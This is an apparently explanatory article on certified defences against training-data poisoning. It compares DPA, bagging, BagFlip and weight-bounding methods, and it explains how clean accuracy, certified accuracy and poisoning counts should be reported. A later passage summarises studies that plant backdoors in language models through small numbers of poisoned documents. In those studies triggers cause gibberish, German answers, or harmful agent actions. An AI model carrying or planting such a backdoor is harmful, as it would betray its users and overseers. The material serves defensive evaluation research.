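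A defender who keeps the standard methods can raise the maximum certifiable radius by using more parts or smaller subsamples. Each model then learns from less data, which tends to lower clean accuracy and can also shrink the vote gaps. When Levine and Feizi increased the number of parts from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10, DPA's maximum certifiable radius rose from 25 to 125, but the median radius fell from 9 to 5.

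### Bounding the trained weights

Another approach uses a single model, so it needs no vote. A neural network's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, calculates a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could reach under any allowed poisoning.

Each weight's range starts as a single point because the method assumes fixed starting weights. It also assumes a fixed order of examples and fixed training settings. At every step, the method bounds how far the current batch could push each weight, allowing for poisoned examples in that batch and for any effect of earlier poisoning, which the existing ranges already contain. It then widens the ranges accordingly.

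After the last step, the method calculates the lowest and highest score each label could receive for a test input, given any weights within the ranges. If the lowest score of the predicted label is above the highest score of every other label, the method certifies the prediction. Repeating the process with larger poisoning amounts gives a certified accuracy curve.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that the poisoning amount on such a curve is a limit per batch, whereas DPA and bagging count changes across the whole training set. They add that if the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the defender has to clip the gradients, which caps how far any one example can move the weights. Without the cap, one extreme example could make the ranges infinitely wide.

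This approach has no ceiling like k/2. It fails when the ranges become too wide to separate the labels, which can happen quickly. The calculation assumes the worst case for every weight at once, although no single poisoned dataset could produce all of those worst cases. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on a toy problem with 128 training points, ten weights and one flipped label. The fast version of their method gave ranges with a total width of 339.7 in about two seconds. A slower calculation reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

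Looser bounds mean lower certified accuracy. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every poisoning amount tested. Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues estimate about 20 hours for DPA's 3,000 models. That estimate may be too high, since Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model for their label-flipping version, or about eight hours in total on one graphics processor, plus the time to learn the shared image features. The models can also train in parallel.

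The method does better with two classes than with many. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. The attacker could mislabel scans of one rare disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 scans per batch were mislabelled.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that, with many classes, the bounds can become useless within a few training steps. One version of their voting method, EnsembleCert, still uses the weight bounds to certify how much poisoning each base classifier's vote can withstand. This extends the method from idealised wide networks to ordinary ones.

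## Why clean accuracy is reported beside certified accuracy

Poisoning cannot change the predictions of a classifier that ignores its training data. For example, CIFAR-10's test set contains 1,000 images from each of ten classes, so a classifier that labels every image "airplane" has a certified accuracy of 10% however much of the training data is poisoned.

As the number of modified training images grows, the certified accuracy of useful classifiers eventually falls below that of a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for every image. For example, bagging with subsamples of 500 images cannot certify any CIFAR-10 image against 70 modified training images, while the constant classifier still has 10% certified accuracy. Someone who saw only that part of the chart would choose the constant classifier, even though it is wrong on 90% of images without any attack. Printing clean accuracy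 beside the curve would make this problem visible.

Clean accuracy is also an upper bound on certified accuracy at every poisoning size. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% cannot have a certified accuracy above 60%, however stable its predictions are.

A classifier can have a large average certified radius and still be inaccurate, even if wrong predictions count as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can reach any average radius, however large. They study attacks on test inputs, where randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input. One example has two equally common classes and compares a constant classifier, which is right on half the inputs, with one that is right on every input with 90% of the vote. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier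 has the larger average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. The accurate classifier leads with 100 copies, but the constant classifier leads again with 200 and stays ahead as the number rises. Its vote is always unanimous, and the provable radius for a unanimous vote keeps growing with more copies, while the radius for a 90% vote levels off.

A more realistic version of the constant classifier ignores only the data that the attacker can change. Cora-ML is a network of 2,810 research papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. If the attacker can only add or delete links, a model that uses each paper's own features and ignores the links is immune. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports that such a model is 74.02% accurate on Cora-ML, and treats any certified accuracy below that as trivial. On CiteSeer, another citation network,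 the model without links is 70.35% accurate, while an ordinary graph network reaches 67.46%. Even a certified accuracy that stayed at 65% on CiteSeer as the attacker changed more links would therefore be worse than what a defender could get by ignoring the links.

Sosnin and colleagues used a similar baseline for their retinal scans. They compared certified accuracy with the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, when it had not yet seen the data that the attacker could poison.

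### What more parts cost

Adding parts to raise DPA's maximum radius usually lowers clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi report the following results for attackers who insert or delete training images. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 kinds of sign.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part (approx.) | Base classifier accuracy | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
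| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, the extra parts raise the median radius by 61 images, or about 14%, but lower clean accuracy by 2.49 points. In a test set of 10,000, that is about 249 more misclassified digits, whether or not anyone attacks. Voting makes up for much of the accuracy the individual models lose. With 3,000 parts, a typical base classifier misclassifies half the digits, but its mistakes are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer usually still gets the most votes.

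On CIFAR-10, more parts make both figures worse, because the base classifiers become so weak that they rarely agree by a wide margin.

The last CIFAR-10 ensemble has no median because its clean accuracy is below 50%. A median of 0 would instead mean that the curve starts at or above 50% and drops below it as soon as the attacker changes one image.

The 1,000-part ensemble can still have higher certified accuracy than the 50-part ensemble at some poisoning amounts, even though it has no median. With 50 parts, certified accuracy is zero for any r above 25, so the 1,000-part ensemble does better at any r in that range where it certifies even a few correct labels.

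For the traffic signs, doubling the number of parts from 50 to 100 cuts the average number of training images per kind of sign in each part from about 18 to 9, and clean accuracy falls by 33 points. The median radius also falls, from 20 to 4, even though having more parts increases the maximum radius.

Bagging has the same trade-off. Jia and colleagues found that larger subsamples raise accuracy at r = 0 but make certified accuracy drop more quickly as r increases.

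### Where the missing percentage points go

At a given poisoning amount, the test inputs that do not count towards certified accuracy fall into three groups: those the classifier gets wrong, those on which it abstains, and those it gets right but cannot certify at that amount. Writing W and A for the shares that are wrong and abstained on, and C for clean accuracy,

1 − CA_r = W + A + (C − CA_r).

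W and A are the same at every r because they describe the classifier before any poisoning. Only the last term grows as r increases.

Take two hypothetical malware detectors, each with a certified accuracy of 60% at r = 20.

| Share of test files at r = 20 | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certified | 60% | 60% |
| Right but uncertified | 35% | 5% |
| Abstained on | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong | 2% | 35% |
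| Clean accuracy | 95% | 65% |

Without an attack, the first detector misclassifies one file in fifty and the second misclassifies one in three. Even a perfect proof could add at most 5 points to the second detector's certified accuracy, so its developers need more accurate base classifiers. A tighter certificate might help the first detector a great deal, although some of its uncertified files may be vulnerable.

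The two published figures are enough for a rough version of this calculation. For bagging on MNIST with subsamples of 100 images, Zhang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.54% and a certified accuracy of 61.46% at R = 0.53%. Certified accuracy is therefore 38.54 points short of 100%, and 33.08 of those points are images that the ensemble labels correctly but cannot certify. For DPA with 50 parts on CIFAR-10, more of the shortfall comes from ordinary errors. At its median radius of 9, at most half of the images lack a correct and certified label, and the ensemble mislabels 29.84% of all images without any attack, so these errors make up at least 59% of the shortfall.

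Bagging can abstain, unlike DPA, and its clean accuracy alone does not separate wrong labels from abstentions. This matters for a malware detector, because a wrong label may let malware through, whereas an abstention can send the file to a human analyst.

An attacker may even try to make a model abstain. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that leave the predicted label unchanged but weaken the certificate on inputs with the trigger, so that the model abstains and someone else has to handle the input. Accuracy and certified robustness stay high on ordinary inputs, so a standard test would not reveal the attack. A defender who knows the normal abstention rate might notice a rise once the system is in use.

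Some wrong predictions are provably stable and others are not. *RAB* (2020), which presents a defence against backdoor attacks, reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and a "certified rate" side by side. The certified rate counts every input with a large enough certificate, whether or not the prediction is correct. In one MNIST experiment, the certified rate was 99.9% and the certified accuracy 99.7% at the smallest radius, so about 0.2% of the images had predictions that were provably stable but wrong.

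### The accuracy of an undefended model

Clean accuracy describes only the defended classifier, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the defence loses. Measuring that loss also requires the accuracy of an undefended model trained on the same unpoisoned data.

On CIFAR-10, DPA with 50 parts has a clean accuracy of 70.16%, while standard image networks trained on all 50,000 images exceed 90%. DPA's certified accuracy at r = 9 is about 50%, some 40 points below the standard networks. Roughly half of that loss occurs before any poisoning, and a chart that starts at 70.16% leaves that half out.

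*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* is unusual in marking the undefended accuracy on its charts. For one common type of graph network on Cora-ML, that accuracy is 78.77%. When the researchers split the training labels into 80 parts, as DPA would, clean accuracy fell to about 40%. The undefended network has a certified accuracy of zero against any amount of poisoning, but only because no proof exists for it. Its accuracy under a real attack might be well above zero.

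The third figure matters when a defender has to decide whether to use the defence at all. Suppose an undefended malware detector is 95% accurate, and a certified one has a clean accuracy of 88% and a certified accuracy of 70% at the poisoning amount that the defender expects. Suppose also that an attack of that size would reduce the undefended detector to 40%. The defence costs 7 points when there is no attack and gains at least 30 when there is one. If q is the probability of an attack, the defence improves average accuracy whenever

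30q > 7(1 − q),

which holds for q above about 19%. The clean and certified figures, 88% and 70%, are not enough to work this out. Average accuracy is also a crude measure of harm, since one piece of malware in the wrong place may cost more than thousands of false alarms, and a defender worried about such a case might accept the 7 points at a much lower probability.

Comparing clean accuracy is fair only if the undefended model has the same resources as the certified ensemble. If the ensemble uses features from a large pretrained network, the undefended model should have them too. Otherwise the features raise only the ensemble's clean accuracy, which hides some of the accuracy lost to the defence.

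### Comparing two defences

Two methods are easy to compare when one has both higher clean accuracy and stronger certificates. On MNIST with flipped labels, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models has a clean accuracy of 93.90% and a median radius of 645 flips. The earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues has a clean accuracy below 60% and cannot certify most images against 200 flips.

More often, one defence has higher clean accuracy while the other's certified accuracy falls more slowly as poisoning increases, so their curves cross. Which one looks better then depends partly on the settings its developers chose. Any defence with an adjustable subsample size or number of parts can trade some clean accuracy for more robustness, and a rival tuned that way will look stronger at large poisoning amounts.

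Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with bagging on MNIST, first at the same subsample size and then at nearly the same clean accuracy. The attacker could change one feature in each poisoned image. With subsamples of 100 images, BagFlip's noise lowered its clean accuracy to 93.62%, compared with 94.54% for bagging. At R = 0.5%, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 75.95% and bagging's was 66.84%, a lead of 9.11 points. Reducing bagging's subsamples to 80 images lowered its clean accuracy to 93.58% and raised its certified accuracy to 71.11%, which cut BagFlip's lead to 4.84 points.

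Nearly half of the original lead therefore came from the settings. The remaining 4.84 points are better evidence that BagFlip's noise helps against this attacker. The curves can cross even when the defences are matched, as they do in the same comparison on EMBER, so comparing them at a single poisoning amount cannot show which is better overall.

Jia and colleagues used the same approach when they compared bagging with two older methods on the digits 1 and 7. They set the amount of noise in each older method so that all three had similar accuracy at r = 0. This gives the methods similar starting points but tests each at only one setting. An older method might do relatively better if all three were compared at a lower clean accuracy.

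A scatter plot can cover many settings at once. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) plots clean accuracy against certified accuracy for several defences for adapting pretrained models with a few labelled examples. Each defence has separate points for its different settings, and points nearer the upper right corner are better on both measures. On every dataset, the paper's own method, LeFCert, was ahead of the others, including DPA with different numbers of groups. Because certified accuracy depends on the poisoning amount, a plot like this complements the usual curve but can't replace it.

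Comparing methods by a single average can hide losses in accuracy. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomised smoothing and found seven that claimed the best average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Their experiments showed that the newer training methods raised the average by doing better on easy inputs and worse on hard ones. The simplest method, which just adds noise to the training data, still had the highest clean accuracy.

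### Whether the trade-off is fixed

Using more parts reduces clean accuracy because each base classifier has less data, so the drop should be smaller if the classifier can learn from fewer examples. Results for the label-flipping version of DPA, whose base classifiers all learn from the full set of unlabelled images, support this. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 parts lowered clean accuracy only from 90.89% to 89.02%, while the median radius rose from 25 flipped labels to 392.

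In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a limit on how many poisoned training examples any defence can tolerate. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, the conjectured limit for staying accurate on that input is N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor that does not depend on N or n.

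More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner finds the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. For any learner trained on N examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can insert or remove around N/n examples on average and leave the learner no more likely to be right than random guessing.

If one example in every n is poisoned, a random set of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so a model that needs n examples to learn the task can rarely get a clean set.

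Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several idealised tasks. In one, the inputs fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to each group. This takes on the order of k clean examples. Each group makes up 1/k of the data, so an attacker who alters about that share can hide the right label for one group. They also prove it for a task in which the learner must memorise every label separately, and for classes that form overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points.

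A learner that always answers "0" is right on every input whose label is 0, no matter what the attacker does. This constant classifier would otherwise be a counterexample to the conjecture, so Wang and colleagues restrict the conjecture to "plausible" learners. In the task with separated groups, for example, swapping two labels throughout the training data must also swap them in a plausible learner's predictions.

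If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its base classifiers are as data-efficient as possible. For example, if each part needs 1,000 examples for the right label to lead by 40% of the votes, a training set of 50,000 makes 50 parts, the lead is 20 votes, and the radius is about 10. If a learner needs only 500 examples for the same 40% lead, there are 100 parts, the lead is 40 votes, and the radius doubles to about 20, while clean accuracy should stay about the same.

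Wang and colleagues tested this by improving the base classifiers' data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images. The improved classifiers matched the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. The researchers then increased the number of parts until the base classifiers' accuracy fell back to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, DPA tolerated about twice as much poisoning on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on the traffic signs. The researchers also trained the improved classifiers for at least three times as many passes over the data, in smaller batches, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain. Whatever the cause, the gain required neither a new kind of proof nor a narrower threat model.

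In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking at similar training images. In earlier tests on CIFAR-10, these classifiers had tolerated far more poisoning than DPA when a low clean accuracy was acceptable. They measured similarity with hand-designed image features, which need no training data. When a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same features was used inside DPA, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence, so the earlier advantage had apparently come from a learner that needed less data.

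Pretrained features also let classifiers learn from fewer examples. Jia and colleagues normally trained each base classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but on only 100 when they used ImageNet features. By the formula in the previous section, the smaller subsamples raise bagging's maximum provable radius for modified images from 69 to 345. Some of the improvement depends on trusting the ImageNet network. If an attacker had poisoned it, every base classifier would inherit the damage and the vote would offer no protection, so this assumption should be stated with the curve.

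Graph networks are a harder case because labels are scarce from the start. Cora-ML has 843 training labels across seven topics, so splitting them into 80 parts leaves about ten per part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* compensates by generating extra labels inside each part. The method first spreads the known labels along citation links, since papers that cite each other often share a topic. It then trains a network on the enlarged set and adds that network's most confident predictions as labels. Finally, it trains the base classifier that will vote.

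This restored clean accuracy on Cora-ML from around 40% to about 80%, and certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of flipped labels grew. The certificate remains valid because each part generates its extra labels without using any other part's labels, so one flipped label can still change only one vote.

A defender who would otherwise use APPNP, an undefended model that reached 85.13% on the same data, loses about 5 points of clean accuracy by using the defence. There seems to be no loss compared with the undefended network at 78.77%, but that network had no generated labels and might have improved with them.

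The same approach works against changes to the links, but it takes more computation. When the links are divided among more than about 50 parts, each part has almost none, so the method has to predict new ones, which takes too much computation on large graphs. Both versions rely on linked items usually belonging to the same class. In a network where they usually belong to different classes, the generated labels and links would often be wrong, and the method would not recover the lost accuracy.

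## What the attacker may change and how the changes are counted

Two defences can have the same certified radius but protect against different attacks, because researchers count changes to the training data in different ways. In the earlier digit example, where 30 of DPA's 50 models voted for 7, the certified radius of 8 covers eight inserted or eight deleted images, but only four modified ones.

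### Insertions, deletions and modifications

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of examples that appear in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned. If an attacker replaces image a with image b, the replacement counts as two changes, because a appears only in the clean set and b only in the poisoned set. This matches how DPA works, because the hash may put a and b in different parts of the training data, and the models trained on those parts may then both change their votes.

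Some modifications do less damage than this rule allows. The hash in the experiments depends only on pixel values, so an image with a flipped label stays in its part and can change only one vote. A radius of 8 therefore covers eight label flips, even though the general rule would count them as 16 changes.

For bagging, Jia and colleagues count a modification as one change. Suppose an attacker turns the clean set into the poisoned set with five deletions and three insertions. This is 5 + 3 = 8 changes under DPA's rule but 5 under bagging's, the larger of the two numbers. Three of the deletions pair with the three insertions to make three modifications, and two deletions remain. A bagging radius of r therefore covers r deletions and r insertions in the same attack, whereas a DPA radius of r covers half as many of each.

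For bagging, there are also separate formulas for attackers who can only insert or only delete. As before, n is the size of the training set, k is the size of each subsample, and the gap is the winning label's lead over the runner-up as a share of all votes. Leaving out the negligible rounding terms, the prediction stays the same under r changes if

- modifications: gap > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^k),
- deletions: gap > 1 − (1 − r/n)^k,
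- insertions: gap > (1 + r/n)^k − 1.

Solving the last two for the largest whole number r gives

r*(deletions) = ⌈n · (1 − (1 − gap)^(1/k)) − 1⌉,

r*(insertions) = ⌈n · ((1 + gap)^(1/k) − 1) − 1⌉.

For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and k = 100, the same votes give three different radii:

| What the attacker can do | Radius with a gap of 0.1 | Radius with a gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Modify images | 30 | 305 |
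| Insert images | 57 | 353 |
| Delete images | 63 | 957 |

Deletion is the weakest attack because it can only remove votes. When an attacker deletes images, every subsample that contained one of them drops out, and the others vote as before. At worst, all the lost votes had gone to the winner, and the lead shrinks by the lost share. Modifications can shrink it by twice that share because the runner-up can also gain those votes.

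Inserting images instead creates new subsamples, each containing at least one inserted image, and all of these may vote for the runner-up. Every old subsample remains and keeps its vote.

Insertions and deletions have similar radii when the gap is small, but at a gap of 0.8 the deletion radius is nearly three times as large. Each deletion removes fewer subsamples than the one before, because earlier deletions have already removed many of the subsamples that contain the image, while each insertion adds more, because the new image can also appear together with those inserted earlier. It takes 957 deletions to remove about 80% of the original subsamples, but only 353 insertions to add that many new ones.

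In Jia and colleagues' charts, the curve for deletions is the highest. The curve for attackers who may mix deletions, insertions and modifications coincides with the curve for modifications alone, because under bagging's counting rule r modifications already use the full allowance of both deletions and insertions.

A defender should choose the radius that matches the changes outsiders can make. Anyone can upload a file to a public malware feed, so if outsiders cannot edit or remove existing files, the insertion radius applies.

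This choice can reverse a comparison between defences. Levine and Feizi note that their median certificates are larger than bagging's. On MNIST, DPA with 1,200 parts has a median of 448 insertions or deletions. In the later bagging experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with subsamples of 100 images, 61.46% of test images had a correct label and a certificate against 318 modifications. The bagging formulas convert that figure into the other two units:

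| Attack | DPA: changes covered for half the test images | Bagging: changes covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | 224 | at least 318 |
| Insertions | 448 | about 360 to 406 |
| Deletions | 448 | at least 1,030 |

DPA does better against insertions, and bagging does better against modifications and deletions. The two experiments used different networks, though their clean accuracies were close.

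### Label flips and the assumption of clean images

On CIFAR-10, the best median for SS-DPA, the label-flipping version of DPA, is 392 flipped labels. The best median for general DPA is 9 insertions or deletions, which covers only four modified images because modifying an image counts as one deletion and one insertion.

SS-DPA's larger figure depends on the unlabelled images being clean, because all its base classifiers share image features learned from them. With 1,000 parts, each classifier is trained on only about 50 labels, but the shared features keep average accuracy at 75.83%, compared with 23.20% for general DPA.

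With 50 parts each, SS-DPA's median is less than three times DPA's. The rest of the difference comes from SS-DPA's ability to use 20 times as many parts with base classifiers that still agree.

The certificate for 392 label flips does not cover altered images. A single poisoned image could affect the shared features and therefore every vote. Inserting an image could also move others into different parts, because SS-DPA assigns images by their position in a sorted list. The proof also assumes that no image appears twice in the training set with different labels.

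These assumptions are reasonable for a company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them. They fail for the malware feed, where the attacker writes the files and antivirus engines supply the labels.

SS-DPA is more fairly compared with the earlier defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which also assumes the attacker leaves the images unchanged and learns features from them without labels. The earlier defence's median on CIFAR-10 is 175 flips.

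### Counts, percentages and shares of a class

A count of poisoned examples, a percentage of the training set and a share of one class can rank the same certificates differently. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The German traffic-sign dataset has 39,209 images of 43 kinds of sign, or about 912 per class. The table converts Levine and Feizi's best medians for both:

| Dataset and attack | Median | Share of the training set | Share of an average class |
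|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 392 | 0.78% | 7.8% |
| Traffic signs, label flips | 176 | 0.45% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions or deletions | 9 | 0.018% | 0.18% |
| Traffic signs, insertions or deletions | 20 | 0.051% | 2.2% |

For label flips, CIFAR-10 has the larger certificate by count and by percentage of the training set, but the traffic signs have the larger certificate as a share of a class. The class share is useful when an attacker wants a classifier to misread one kind of sign, since they can concentrate all their changes on images of that sign.

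Some research on attacks gives the poisoning rate as a share of one class, though this isn't obvious from the numbers. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the features of examples that already have the label the classifier is meant to give after the attack, so the attacker can poison at most one class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defines the poisoning rate of such attacks as a share of that class. With ten equally large classes, 50% of one class is 5% of the training set, so the attack belongs at 5% on a chart of certified accuracy against R.

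Reporting a certificate as a percentage can also hide a change in protection when the training set grows. Suppose a defender uses bagging with subsamples of 100 images and a gap of 0.8. With 60,000 training images, the certificate covers 305 modifications, or 0.51%. With 600,000 images and the same gap, it covers 3,057 modifications, about ten times as many. That is still 0.51%, so both certificates fall at the same point on a percentage axis.

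Whether this tenfold increase makes the defender safer depends on whether the attacker's resources grow with the dataset. If the attacker always controls the same share of contributors, the larger dataset gives no extra protection, and it is natural to count the changes as a percentage. If the attacker can produce only a fixed number of examples, the larger dataset is much safer.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not grow with the dataset either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 large language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

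The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

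Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. They caution that they tested only a few simple behaviours and that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in one experiment. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

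Recent research supports the emphasis on counts but suggests that no single number applies to every attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs and found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model acquired a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour, a harmful action by an AI agent, and also put their models through the later stages of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the effect was weak and comes from a single training run. At a higher dose, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, even though all trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore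 seems to depend on the behaviour and the model.

The proportion of clean data can also matter, and some clean data can unexpectedly make an attack more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples, some of them poisoned to make the model answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. The attack worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, with German answers to 58.7% of such prompts. It did not work at all when every example was poisoned.

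A certified accuracy curve cannot rise as the poisoning amount increases, because that amount is an upper limit. An attacker with a budget of 30,000 examples may choose to poison only 9,000.

These language models had no certified defence, so the experiments show what is enough to attack ordinary training. They also show that a tiny percentage of a huge dataset can be a practical attack, which is easy to miss on a chart with a percentage axis. If the first mark on the axis is 0.1%, the successful attack on the 13-billion-parameter model lies about one six-hundredth of the way to it. A certificate that holds up to 0.1% would cover this attack in principle, if it also allowed for the trigger, but a reader could easily assume that no real attacks lie so close to zero. Charts should therefore give the size of the training set next to any percentage, so that readers can work out the number of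 poisoned examples.

Counting poisoned examples also has a weakness, because an attacker who can make them easily can exceed whatever number the defender planned for. In 2023, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi proposed measuring attacks by time instead. Their threat model limits how long before training the attack began and how long it lasted, but not the number of poisoned examples. If a defender trains each voting model on data from a different period, an attack that lasts one week can reach only a few of the models, however many files it adds. The guarantee requires reliable dates, since an attacker who can backdate files could spread one week's work over several years.

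### When the test input may change too

DPA and bagging certificates assume that nobody has tampered with the test input. They therefore give no protection against the malware signature attack described at the start, even if the attacker poisons far fewer files than the certified radius. Adding the signature to the test file makes it a different input from the one that was certified.

A certificate against backdoor attacks has to hold for every version of the test input that the attacker could produce, and it can do so only if the attacker's changes are limited. An attacker who could replace the whole input might swap a picture of a 7 for a picture of a 1, and an accurate classifier should then change its answer. Zhang and colleagues apply the same limit to the test input as to each poisoned training example. In most of their backdoor experiments, the limit is one feature, such as a single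 pixel.

At R = 0, certified accuracy against backdoors measures resistance to altered test inputs alone, and it can be far below clean accuracy.

Before each vote, BagFlip adds the same kind of random noise to the test input as to the training examples. In BagFlip-0.8, each feature keeps its value with probability 0.8.

Take a simple case with two labels and pixels that are either black or white. In 80% of the votes on a test image, a given pixel keeps its original colour, and in the other 20% it has the opposite colour. If an attacker flips that pixel in the test image, the two proportions swap. Suppose that the winning label gets every vote in which the pixel has its original colour, and a share q of the others. Its total is

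0.8 + 0.2q before the attack, and 0.2 + 0.8q after it.

To keep a majority after the attack, q must be above 0.375, so the total before the attack must be above 87.5%. The certificate has to allow for this worst possible split of the votes. An image whose correct label gets 80% of the votes counts towards clean accuracy, but it has no certificate against even one changed pixel, even if the training data is clean.

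More noise lowers the required share, to about 78.6% with BagFlip-0.7, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so the models may agree less.

Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB, the earlier backdoor defence, on two small tasks, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart and telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. In both tasks, the attacker may change one feature per image.

| Task | Method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Certified accuracy at R = 0 | Certified accuracy at a larger R |
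|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% at R = 1.5% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | BagFlip-0.8 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% at R = 1.5% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | BagFlip-0.7 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% at R = 1.5% |
| Airplanes and birds | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% at R = 0.1% |
| Airplanes and birds | BagFlip-0.8 | 73.1% | 16.8% | 11.0% at R = 0.1% |
| Airplanes and birds | BagFlip-0.7 | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% at R = 0.1% |

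On the digits, RAB classifies every unaltered image correctly but cannot certify about a quarter of them against one changed pixel. BagFlip-0.8's certified accuracy against one changed pixel is only 1.2 points below its ordinary accuracy. On airplanes and birds, RAB certifies no images, although its ordinary accuracy is about the same as BagFlip's. Adding noise to BagFlip on this task, by moving from 0.8 to 0.7, lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points and raises certified accuracy at R = 0 by 24.2 points.

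The first column of percentages gives accuracy on ordinary test images after training on datasets that already contained a backdoor, which the researchers did to match the set-up in RAB. It therefore differs slightly from clean accuracy as defined earlier. They also left out the correction for testing many images at once, so the 99.9% confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to the whole column of results together.

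A percentage can also mislead when comparing FeatFlip, another backdoor defence, with BagFlip-0.95. On the digits 1 and 7, when the attacker may change one pixel or the label of each poisoned image, FeatFlip has 98% accuracy and 36% certified accuracy at R = 0, while BagFlip-0.95 has 97% and 81%. At R = 0.5%, FeatFlip's certified accuracy drops to zero and BagFlip-0.95's is still 60%.

FeatFlip's certified accuracy of zero at 0.5% poisoning comes from a training set of only 100 images, because its calculation for full MNIST would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory. Half a percent of 100 images is less than one image, so the zero means that FeatFlip cannot certify anything against a single poisoned image. The full training set for this task has 13,007 images, and 0.5% of that is 65 images. BagFlip's advantage at 0.5% is therefore much larger by count than the shared percentage suggests.

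BagFlip also gives useful backdoor certificates on all ten MNIST digits and on Contagio, a malware dataset. On the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, its certified radii against backdoors are almost zero. The need for near-unanimous votes probably explains much of this, since BagFlip misclassifies or abstains on about a fifth of EMBER files even without an attack.

The EMBER result matters because the main threat in malware detection is a signature in new malware. Against a trigger-less attacker who may change one feature in each poisoned file, BagFlip-0.95 has a certified accuracy of 75.93% at R = 0.07% and 57.36% at R = 0.20%. This protection disappears once the attacker can also change one feature of the malware itself, so a security company that looked only at the trigger-less curve might overestimate how well its detector is protected.

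### Joint certificates from differential privacy

BagFlip's proof is designed for its particular kind of noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May 2026, is more general. It separately bounds how far poisoning can shift the random outcome of training and how far an altered test input can shift the random outcome of prediction. A numerical procedure then combines the two bounds into one certificate, so a defender can replace the training method without redoing the whole proof.

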